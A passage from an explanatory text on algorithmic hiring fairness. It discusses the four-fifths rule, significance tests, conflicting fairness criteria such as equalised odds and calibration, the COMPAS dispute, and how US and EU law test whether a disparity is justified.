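An auditor also has to find out which cut-off the employer really uses. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. They counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as the company advised. But some clients split the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others sorted applicants into five tiers. If an employer mostly interviews people in the top tier, the ratio at 0.5 is a poor measure of the disparity in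 who gets an interview.

A ratio can make a disparity look larger or smaller depending on whether it compares selection rates or rejection rates. In the example, the classifier rejects 62.5% of A and 77.5% of B. B's rejection rate is 1.24 times A's, which looks much milder than an impact ratio of 0.60. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio of selection rates looks milder instead. In the EEOC's illustration, an arrest-record check disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic people are 2.5 times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact because the figures come from a large national sample and the difference matters in practice. The z-test avoids the problem because the gap between rejection rates has the same size and standard error as the gap between selection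 rates.

The ratio can change with the applicant pool even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose 100 people in B whom the classifier would have rejected give up beforehand, perhaps because the online form is long and confusing. B's selection rate becomes 90/300 = 30%, and the ratio rises to 0.80. Under the Guidelines, someone who withdraws voluntarily no longer counts as an applicant, but an employer may have to justify a requirement that drives away one group disproportionately. If a recruitment drive instead adds 100 people from B to the original pool and the classifier rejects them all, the ratio falls to 0.48. This is why section 4D makes an exception for special recruiting programmes that produce an atypical pool.

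Sometimes the comparison is with the general population instead of applicants, as with the census figures in *Griggs*. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of women hired as firefighters to serve Brooklyn. The results may differ depending on whether the comparison is with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population, though courts do not always reject general population figures.

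A classifier is often one of several stages in a selection process. If a group has an impact ratio of 0.85 at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61, which fails. A later stage can also hide a disparity from an earlier one. Suppose the classifier selects 225 of 600 applicants from group A and 90 of 400 from group B, and interviewers then choose 45 of those from A and 30 of those from B. The final hiring rate is 7.5% for both groups, so it doesn't show the disparity that the classifier caused.

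Under the Guidelines, the agencies start with that total, called the "bottom line". If it shows no adverse impact, they will usually not examine the separate stages. But the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result is no defence when one stage unlawfully excludes people, because Title VII protects the individuals who failed at that stage. An employer should therefore measure the classifier itself as well as the final hires.

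Bommasani and colleagues found that measuring disparity across all jobs together gave a very different result from measuring it job by job. Their data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had also pooled the data and reported nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny. But the Guidelines apply to each job separately. For black applicants, 772 positions had enough data to test. In 136 of them, or 17.6%, the ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96. The pooled ratio hid these disparities because black applicants did relatively well in other positions.

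In hundreds of tests, some results will be significant by luck. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter standard designed to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The share of positions flagged for adverse impact against black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%. For Hispanic applicants it fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, so most of that apparent problem could have been noise. The evidence for black applicants held up much better. It may even understate the problem, because Bommasani and colleagues required both a low ratio and a significant difference, whereas under section 4D a ratio above 0.8 can sometimes be adverse impact too. However, only about 40% of applicants had reported their race, and those who did may not be typical.

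The Guidelines compare every racial or ethnic group with the group that has the highest selection rate. In the EEOC's example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios for the last three are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the four-fifths rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians. The agencies do not generally expect this calculation for a group that makes up less than 2% of the relevant labour force or of the applicants. With more groups, it is also more likely that one will have a high rate by chance, which lowers the ratios for the others.

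**Intersections.** Under the same *Questions & Answers*, employers need not compare subgroups such as black women and white men. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one against a subgroup. A classifier can easily violate this assumption about typical procedures. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply from each of two racial groups. The classifier selects 50 men and 30 women from the first group, and 30 men and 50 women from the second. Both groups have a selection rate of 40%, as do men and women overall, so every comparison the agencies expect gives a ratio of 1. Yet the selection rate for men in the second group is only 0.60 times the rate for men in the first. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) makes the general point that equal rates for groups do not imply equal rates for the subsets within them. Subgroups are worth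 checking, although their rates are less reliable because they contain fewer people.

### How the rule became a metric

Watkins and colleagues argue that computer scientists have confused three things called "disparate impact": a body of law, a court's finding that someone has broken it, and a formula. The formula comes from Feldman and colleagues, who define a data set as having disparate impact when

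(selection rate of the minority) / (selection rate of the majority) ≤ 0.8

This formula turns what section 4D generally treats as evidence into a definition and extends the rule from employment to any decision with a good and a bad outcome. It also reduces several racial groups to two and replaces the group with the highest selection rate with the majority.

The last change can reverse the result. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, includes a hiring task in which one model selected 50.0% of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of black women. The white men's rate divided by the highest rate, that of black women, is 0.77, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If the white men's rate is the denominator instead, the ratio is 1.29 and the formula detects no disparity. Watkins and colleagues show an easy fix, which is to divide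 every group's rate by the highest rate and report the lowest ratio. The 0.77 ratio was based on only 24 invented profiles and was the only one of 34 to fall below 0.8.

The other changes are harder to undo because the formula has spread through software. Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six came with a suggested threshold of 80%. The open-source ones alone had more than 600,000 downloads. The documentation for pymetrics's Audit-AI called the ratio of 0.8 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another toolkit, Aequitas, counted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, including ratios of false positive rates. The classifier in the example rejects people from B 1.24 times as often as people from A, so under Aequitas's range it would pass on rejection rates but fail badly on selection rates. Microsoft's Fairlearn had no suggested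 threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for one there and then took 0.8 from a rival toolkit.

*Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) quotes the four-fifths rule with the words "must be at least" inserted in brackets, then inverts the fraction to conclude that a model's loss on an individual may grow to at most five fourths of its original value. A developer may have good reasons for this limit, but the EEOC's authority does not support it, because nothing in the Guidelines connects a difference in hiring rates with a model's loss.

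Watkins and colleagues point out that courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule. Two common tests are the chi-squared test, which for two groups is equivalent to squaring *z*, and Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly and suits small samples. The two occasionally disagree, and a judge then has to decide which fits the facts. Watkins and colleagues are right about the law. An impact ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and no toolkit can calculate business necessity. But they go too far in calling the metric "irrelevant" to such a finding. A court deciding whether a statistically significant gap is large enough to matter needs a measure of its size, and the impact ratio is a natural one.

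The agencies had a decent reason for choosing a simple threshold. They pointed out that when an employer selects few people, a significance test will often fail to confirm even a large real difference, as in the example with 40 applicants from each group. A rule based on significance alone would have cleared most small employers. A rejected applicant's lawyer or a personnel manager can also calculate the ratio in a minute without a statistician. *AgentFairBench* observes that the rule "takes no view on sampling error", which makes it usable in enforcement but also quick to flag disparities in small samples. That is true of the ratio alone, but the exceptions in section 4D do address sampling error.

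A company that screens a million applicants will find almost any gap statistically significant, so it also needs a threshold to separate serious disparities from trivial ones. The number 0.8 has no special justification here, and a developer should not treat it as a safe harbour. In the third row of the table, the ratio is 0.90 among 10,000 applicants, but 150 fewer people from B got through than if the classifier had selected them at A's rate. It is better to report the ratio, the gap in percentage points and the significance test together.

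### How European courts compare groups

European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The Court of Justice came closest to describing a method in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a case about a British rule that protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. The Court thought it best to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet this condition with the same proportions for women. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, a ratio of 0.89. The Court doubted that this difference was large enough by itself, but added that a smaller disparity could count if it persisted over a long period. It left the final assessment to the British courts.

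Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that this openness is deliberate. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is, and which statistics are relevant. Wachter and colleagues value this flexibility but warn that without an agreed measure, companies can choose whichever one makes their systems look best.

They propose conditional demographic disparity as a common starting point, in keeping with what they call the Court's "gold standard" of comparison. Without any conditions, one compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected:

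disparity = (B's share of those rejected) − (B's share of those selected)

In the example, the classifier rejects 375 people from A and 310 from B, so B makes up 310/685 = 45.3% of those rejected. B makes up 90/315 = 28.6% of those selected, so the disparity is 16.7 percentage points. The conditional version repeats this calculation among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the job they applied for.

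Suppose the 1,000 applicants had in fact applied for two different jobs, one much easier to get than the other:

| Job | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's share of rejected | B's share of selected | Disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 207 of 450 (46%) | 48 of 100 (48%) | 17.6% | 18.8% | −1.2 |
| Office | 18 of 150 (12%) | 42 of 300 (14%) | 66.2% | 70.0% | −3.8 |
| Both together | 225 of 600 (37.5%) | 90 of 400 (22.5%) | 45.3% | 28.6% | +16.7 |

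B does slightly better than A in each job but much worse overall, because most of its members applied for the office job, where the classifier rejects nearly everyone. The average of the two conditional disparities, weighted by the number of applicants, is −2.4 points. If B's rates within each job had been a little lower than A's, conditioning would have shrunk the gap without reversing it. Conditioning can also reveal a gap, as it did when Bommasani and colleagues separated the pymetrics data by position.

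The result then depends on which condition is chosen. The job applied for seems a fair condition, unless the employer steered people from B towards the office job. Other conditions would excuse almost any disparity. If someone had analysed Duke Power's diploma requirement separately for people with and without diplomas, the disparity would have disappeared, because everyone with a diploma met the requirement and everyone without one failed it, whatever their race. Before conditioning on a trait, someone has to decide whether the employer was entitled to select people by it, and Wachter and colleagues leave that decision to the judge.

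## Choosing among fairness criteria that conflict

When an auditor compares two groups, it seems especially reasonable to account for whether people have the quality the employer wants. If a classifier selects qualified people from both groups equally often, the employer can argue that it treats the groups alike even when their overall selection rates differ. Most fairness criteria in computer science account for this quality in some form. These criteria sound similar, but a classifier can rarely meet them all, so a developer has to choose among them.

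### Five criteria

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 300 of the 600 in group A and 120 of the 400 in group B are qualified, so the base rates (the shares who are qualified) are 50% and 30%. The classifier selects 225 people from A, of whom 180 are qualified, and 90 from B, of whom 72 are qualified.

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a person is qualified, Ŷ = 1 means the classifier selects them, and S is their score. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) is the share of qualified members of group A whom the classifier selects.

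- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B). The rates are 37.5% and 22.5%, so the classifier fails.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that qualified people have the same chance in either group: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B). The classifier passes, because it selects 60% of the qualified people in each group.
- Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well, so that unqualified people also have the same chance: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, B). The classifier fails, because it selects 45 of A's 300 unqualified members (15%) and 18 of B's 280 (6.4%).
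- Predictive parity requires equal precision, which is the share of selected people who are qualified: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B). The classifier passes with 80% in both groups.
- Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every score s.

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once the employer applies a cut-off. Suppose that in groups A and B, 90% of people who score 0.9 are qualified, as are 60% of those who score 0.6. The employer selects everyone above 0.5. If 80% of those selected from group A scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.6, the precision for group A is 84%. If the proportions are reversed in group B, its precision is 66%.

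In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. An employer can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully from one group and carelessly from the other, which may happen by accident when there is little data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. In the example, a classifier that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

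### The identity behind the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the criteria conflict by means of an identity that holds for any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the group's base rate, PPV ("positive predictive value") is precision, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN are qualified, and the classifier selects TPR × pN of them. They make up a share PPV of everyone selected, so the total selected is TPR × pN/PPV. Of those selected, TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV are unqualified. Dividing this number by the (1 − p)N unqualified people in the group gives the false positive rate.

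Dividing the total selected by N instead gives a companion identity:

selection rate = p × TPR/PPV

If precision is 80% and the true positive rate is 60% for both groups, the first identity gives A, with a base rate of 50%, a false positive rate of 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.6 = 15%. For B, with a base rate of 30%, it gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.6 = 6.4%. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives or selects no qualified people.

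The second identity matters more for the four-fifths rule. When precision and the true positive rate are equal across groups, they cancel out, and the impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates, 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Improving the classifier's accuracy will not raise this ratio as long as both measures stay equal across groups.

Suppose the employer equalises the odds instead, by raising B's false positive rate to 15%. The classifier now selects 72 qualified and 42 unqualified people from B, or 28.5% of the group. All 24 additional people are unqualified, so B's precision falls to 63%. The impact ratio rises to 0.76, which is still below four fifths. With these base rates, a classifier with equalised odds reaches a ratio of 0.8 only if it selects qualified people at no more than three times the rate of unqualified people. The ratio falls towards 0.60 as the classifier gets better at distinguishing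 the two.

Demographic parity would require 150 selections from B. To keep B's precision at 80%, the classifier would have to select all 120 qualified members of B. If it still selected only 72 of them, precision would be 48%.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities, before anyone applies a cut-off. They showed that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The first condition is calibration within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do too.

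A short argument shows why. Let *a* be the average score of qualified people and *b* that of unqualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

which rearranges to p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b. This must hold in both groups with the same *a* and *b*. If *b* is above zero, then p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a) in both groups, so the base rates are equal. If *b* is zero, then *a* must be 1, and every qualified person scores 1 while everyone else scores 0.

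Neither exception applies to most employers, because they cannot predict job performance perfectly and base rates usually differ at least a little. Tolerating small violations does not remove the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately satisfy all three conditions only when one of the exceptions approximately holds. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores from a panel of human interviewers.

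### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers worked out these results during an argument about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts, which produce these rates when "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more out of 10:

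| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Unlike in hiring, a "positive" here is an unfavourable result. A false positive is someone whom COMPAS labelled higher risk but who was not arrested again, and this happened to black defendants almost twice as often as to white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, answered that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row shows. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy the judges who used the score, but would look very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

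ProPublica and Northpointe both had the arithmetic right. Chouldechova showed that with base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, any score with equal precision must have unequal error rates. By her identity, the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates, 1.91, is the product of three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, and the slightly higher precision for black defendants contributes 0.85. The remaining factor, 1.38, comes from the higher true positive rate for black defendants. Northpointe could have changed that factor, and so the gap ProPublica found, by moving the cut-off for one group, though this would have made precision less equal.

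*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling ProPublica's data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes precision and the base rates but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

COMPAS risk scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who treated men and women with the same score alike would therefore have been too harsh on women, and correcting the score requires information about sex. Wisconsin uses separate scores for men and women for this reason.

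### Which criterion fits discrimination law

A disparate impact case starts with selection rates, and the four-fifths rule is in effect demographic parity with some tolerance. The employer can then justify a gap by business necessity. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, observe that demographic parity leaves out this justification. They consider equalised odds and predictive parity closer to the law when accuracy can count as a business necessity. That is plausible for step 2, but an employer cannot avoid step 1 by satisfying either criterion. The classifier in the example has equal precision and equal true positive rates across groups, and a plaintiff can still point to a selection-rate ratio of 0.60.

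Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell write in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that in Europe, too, some of the courts' tests for indirect discrimination match demographic parity. The courts do not demand exact equality, and they also consider how many people a rule affects.

They may also consider the direction of the disparity. Weerts and colleagues discuss *YS v NK*, a case about a cut to large pensions that fell mainly on older men. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, attributed any heavier effect on men to their higher pay and their over-representation in management. She thought the cut needed less justification because it did not worsen the existing inequality between the sexes. None of the five criteria can express this reasoning, because each formula treats the two groups symmetrically.

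### When the labels record past bias

Four of the five criteria compare the classifier's output with a label recording who is qualified. Suppose that 200 of B's 400 applicants are qualified, the same proportion as in A, but biased managers recorded only 120 of them as qualified. A classifier that reproduces the records perfectly selects 300 people from A and 120 from B. It makes no errors relative to the records, so it meets equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though it selects all of A's qualified applicants and only 60% of B's. Of the measures discussed here, only the impact ratio, at 0.60, indicates a problem.

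Wachter and colleagues call a criterion "bias preserving" if a classifier that predicts its labels perfectly always satisfies it. They applied this test to 20 criteria from a 2018 review and counted 13 as bias preserving. Two of the 13 qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected trait. They call the rest, including demographic parity and its conditional version, "bias transforming" because a developer who uses them must decide openly which disparities to accept.

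They read EU law as aiming at substantive equality, and so at changing an unequal status quo. They conclude that a company that relies on a bias-preserving criterion in a field with a history of inequality gives claimants evidence of discrimination. The company may also find the disparity hard to justify, because a bias-transforming criterion would have been a less harmful means to the same end. They recommend bias-transforming criteria for decisions about people in such fields, and both kinds for diagnosing problems.

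The warning about labels is sound, but the legal argument goes too far. A claimant challenges a selection rule and its effects, so a court would compare the rule with other workable rules, not one fairness metric with another. An auditor also cannot use the test of a perfect classifier to find out whether the labels are biased. Equalised odds preserves a bias if the label is a prejudiced manager's rating, but much less so if the label is the number of parcels a courier delivered. Wachter and colleagues accept that bias-transforming criteria can also do harm. If a bank enforced demographic parity blindly, it might lend to people who cannot repay, and more members of the disadvantaged group could go bankrupt.

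### What each criterion assumes about merit

Yeom and Tschantz trace much of the disagreement to beliefs about the data. They distinguish the quality that matters, such as ability to do the job, from the label used as a proxy for it. Under the assumption "We're All Equal", the groups do not differ in that quality, so any difference in their labels is an error. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the labels are accurate.

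They then propose that the gap in selection rates should be no larger than the gap in the real quality, a standard on which holders of both beliefs might agree. If all groups are equal in that quality, the permitted gap is zero, which leads to demographic parity. If the labels are accurate, equalised odds is enough, because it makes the gap in selection rates equal to (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates. In the example, that is 0.45 × 20 = 9 percentage points.

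Predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups, does not prevent large gaps in selection rates. Suppose an employer selects 375 people from group A, including all 300 who are qualified, and only five from group B, four of whom are qualified. Precision is 80% in both groups, but the selection rates are 62.5% and 1.25%. Equal precision alone therefore does not seem enough to prove fairness. Northpointe relied mainly on it to defend COMPAS, although the disparities in COMPAS were less extreme than in this example.

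Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, so some methods interpolate between the criteria. Nobody can measure the real quality directly, but evidence can make one assumption more credible. At Duke Power, employees without diplomas performed well, which was a reason to doubt that diplomas measured ability. High accuracy on tainted labels is much weaker evidence, and by Weerts and colleagues' reasoning, it should also carry little weight as a justification.

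Employers also can't measure every criterion on their own applicants. They can calculate selection rates for everyone and, in time, precision for the people they hired. But a true positive rate depends on how many of the rejected applicants were qualified, and the employer never sees them work. Wachter and colleagues note that the only way to find out would often be to accept some applicants at random. When an employer reports equalised odds, the figures therefore usually come from old data.

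### The objection that parity does harm

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject all of these criteria as design targets. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying one threshold to everyone. For bail, the threshold depends on how many people society is willing to detain to prevent one violent crime. If the number is four, a judge should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of committing such a crime.

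Under a single threshold, error rates normally differ between groups because the groups contain different mixes of high-risk and low-risk people. In Broward County, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again for violent offences. A false positive rate averages over everyone above the threshold, not just those near it, so it is a poor measure of whether the judge held borderline cases in both groups to the same standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

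Equalising false positive rates then requires a different threshold for each group. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, the least harmful way to do this in Broward County would be to detain black defendants above a risk of 31% and white defendants above 17%. (Their text swaps the two figures, but this contradicts their explanation that white defendants would face too strict a standard.) White defendants with a risk of 20% would be jailed unnecessarily, while black defendants with a risk of 30% would go free. Since most violent crime happens between people who know each other, other black residents would bear much of the harm from crimes committed by those released. Both groups would be worse off than with a single threshold.

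Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that false positive rates can improve for bad reasons. If the police arrested many more black people for minor drug offences, and judges released them as low risk, the false positive rate for black defendants would fall. Starting from ProPublica's counts, 1,000 such arrests would cut the rate from 45% to 29%, although nobody would be better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel also made the risk estimates for black defendants steadily less informative while keeping the threshold at 25%. The two groups' false positive rates became equal when the estimates for black defendants were barely better than guessing.

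Corbett-Davies and Goel find calibration desirable but too weak. A bank could score people by neighbourhood alone and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted at the same rate, the scores would be calibrated, yet the bank could use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas. They are therefore not troubled by the impossibility theorems, which in their view mostly show that several flawed criteria are incompatible with one another.

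### Replies to the objection

The case for a single threshold depends on accurate risk estimates, which require accurate labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that arrest records are not accurate labels for minor offences and that there is no easy solution. They suggest predicting violent crime instead, because arrests for it are probably less biased. Many employers have no comparable alternative, because their labels are managers' opinions. If the estimates are biased, a single threshold only applies the same rule to everyone, as Duke Power's diploma requirement did.

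Defenders of error-rate criteria can also reply that unequal false positive rates have real effects on people, whether or not those effects are justified. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty than low-risk ones. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short penalties. If the label "higher risk" added a year in jail, then by ProPublica's figures, black defendants who did not reoffend would serve an average of about two and a half months more than white defendants who did not.

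Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds as an incentive. If a bank predicts badly for a minority, the harm usually falls on creditworthy members of that minority, who are refused loans. Equalised odds makes the bank bear the cost, so it has a reason to collect better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that unequal false positive rates need not come from worse information. In their Broward County model, prediction was slightly better for black defendants than for white ones. This is a good reason not to treat a gap in error rates as proof of poor data. Their experiment with degraded estimates is a weaker objection to equalised odds. Making estimates less informative also makes it harder to identify the people who do reoffend, and an auditor who compared true positive rates as well would probably notice this.

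The claim that parity harms the protected group is also weaker for hiring than for bail or lending, because it depends on the assumption that the harms and benefits of each decision stay within the person's own community. A borrower who defaults suffers, but when an employer lowers the bar for group B, B's members gain jobs, while the employer and the displaced applicants from A bear most of the harm. That may be unfair to those applicants, and it may well be unlawful, but it does not harm B the way a bad loan does. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that different standards may be justified when decisions have wider effects, such as improving the long-run distribution of wealth or giving students a more diverse class, and deny only that the standard formulas are a good guide to such cases.

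An employer should weigh the fairness criteria according to the quality of its labels. Calibration and equal error rates can help explain a gap in selection rates when the labels record actual performance, but they explain very little when the labels record opinions. In that case, the employer should first look for better labels.

The developer should also choose the criteria before seeing the results. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, calls picking a flattering metric "fairness hacking". In the applicant example, the employer could do this by truthfully advertising equal precision and equal opportunity without mentioning the impact ratio of 0.60. Meding expects technical standards to clarify what the EU's AI Act requires.

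## Testing whether a disparity is justified

An employer whose classifier selects 37.5% of group A and 22.5% of group B can still defend itself by justifying the gap. It must pass the proportionality test in Europe or prove business necessity in the United States. Both defences require evidence about the model, and high accuracy is only a small part of that evidence.

### The European test applied to a classifier

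Before justifying a disparity, an employer may deny that its rule caused one. Bilka, the company in the leading European case, did this by citing figures showing that women made up 72% of its staff but received 81.3% of its pensions. Wachter and colleagues note that the Court ignored these figures and looked only at the part-timers whom the scheme excluded. This denial is even harder to sustain when the employer uses a classifier, because anyone with the model and the applications can rerun it and count the rejections.

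The employer then needs a legitimate aim. In *Bilka* the Court required the company's measure to "correspond to a real need on the part of the undertaking". Hiring people who will do the job well is such a need. Wachter and colleagues think it unlikely that purely economic reasons would be enough by themselves, so an employer should not rely on the software being cheaper than recruiters. A classifier's label is the best evidence of its aim. If the employer says it wants good performers but trained the model to predict who will stay for a year, its justification does not match the model it uses.

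To show that the screen is suitable, the employer needs evidence that it selects qualified people. The screen in the example seems to do so, since 252 of the 315 people it selects are qualified, whereas 315 applicants drawn at random would include about 132. But these numbers are reliable only if the label correctly records who is qualified. Weerts and colleagues describe a résumé screener that Amazon developed but says it never used. It had learned from mostly male hires to mark applicants down for signs that they were women.

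Weerts and colleagues add that accuracy on test data may not last once the applicant pool or the labour market changes. A better test would be to compare recent hires' scores with their later job performance, separately for each group. The employer must also pursue its aim consistently. If applicants with a friend in the company can skip the screen, a judge may doubt that the employer needs it.

Necessity depends on whether a less discriminatory model would achieve the same aim. Suppose a second model selects 210 people from A and 105 from B. The impact ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and the number of qualified people selected falls from 252 to 250. A judge could reasonably treat the models as equally good at selecting qualified people, since another batch of applicants might easily reverse such a small difference. The burden of proof is on the employer, so an employer that never tested a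 second model will struggle to prove necessity.

A judge who thinks the loss of two people matters should count it when weighing benefit against harm in the final step. If the employer keeps the first model, it gains two qualified people, but 15 more members of B miss an interview. The judge can also consider how much the decision matters to those people and whether anyone reviews unusual cases.

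Hacker (2022), in *Discrimination and AI*, discusses two court cases about automated decisions. One concerned a pandemic grant that the British government paid to self-employed people in 2020. The grant was 80% of their average trading profits over the previous three years, with no allowance for maternity leave, so women who had taken leave in those years received less. The High Court in London found no discrimination and added that the government could justify the scheme even if it did discriminate, because automation was quicker, cheaper, simpler and more resistant to fraud. The Court of Appeal later found that the scheme did discriminate but accepted the justification.

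Hacker objects that automation is always quicker and cheaper, so this reasoning would excuse almost any automated rule. He accepts that the scheme was suitable and necessary but thinks it failed to strike a fair balance, because there was a simple fix. Women could have declared their maternity leave, and officials could have calculated their earlier profits by hand. That sounds more like an argument that the scheme was unnecessary, which suggests that the steps are hard to separate. The High Court also asked only whether the policy was "manifestly without reasonable foundation", a lenient standard that a private employer should not expect.

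Deliveroo's Italian branch lost the other case. It gave riders with high scores first choice of working hours. Riders lost points if they missed a booked slot and gained them by working on Friday evenings. A labour court in Bologna found indirect discrimination and no justification, because the system ignored good reasons for being absent, such as a sick child, a disability or a strike. The scores may well have predicted which riders would turn up, but that was not enough to justify the system.

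### Business necessity and validation studies

American employers usually prove business necessity with a validation study. Of the kinds that the Uniform Guidelines describe, the one that best suits a classifier correlates scores with job performance. The employer picks a measure of performance, such as sales or error rates, and records it alongside the score for a sample of *n* employees. It then calculates the correlation *r*, which is 0 if scores and performance are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. The Guidelines generally require the correlation to be significant at the 5% level, which the employer can check with

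*t* = *r* × √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

A *t* value of about 2 or more is statistically significant. If the correlation *r* is 0.25, a sample of 100 employees gives a *t* of 2.6 and the screen passes, but a sample of 40 gives only 1.6 and the screen fails.

A correlation of 0.25 means that scores account for only about 6% of the variation in performance (*r*² = 0.0625). With 10,000 employees, even a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant, though scores then account for only 0.04% of the variation. If significance were the only requirement, a large company could therefore validate a nearly useless model. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they warn that agencies will look closely at a procedure that combines a large sample, a low correlation and a large adverse impact.

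In a validation study, the measure of job performance matters as much as the test's correlation with it. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that compared test scores with supervisors' rankings, because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had applied. The study also covered only experienced white workers, while the company gave its tests to younger, inexperienced applicants, many of whom were not white. Many classifiers have the same weaknesses, since their labels are often managers' ratings and their training data cover only the people the company hired. The Guidelines also expressly exclude a vendor's promotional material as evidence of validity.

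An employer may also have to defend its cut-off. A correlation shows that higher scores tend to go with better work, but not that someone who scores 0.69 would do the job badly. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a case about a running test for transit police, a federal appeals court held that a cut-off must reflect the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. The court upheld the test three years later on better evidence. Other courts have been less strict, and the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 reading of Title VII would spare employers most of this work.

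American law has no separate step for weighing benefit against harm. If an employer has validated its screen and the plaintiff cannot identify an equally good alternative, the screen should survive a challenge even if the disparity is very large. The same screen could in principle still fail the European test.

### Hacker's fast track

Hacker warned in 2018 that the statistical basis of machine learning gives companies a "fast-track to justification", because almost any company can produce a figure showing that its classifier predicts something. The legal scholar Pablo Martínez-Ramil, whom Weerts and colleagues quote, expects most indirect discrimination by machine-learning systems to pass the proportionality test.

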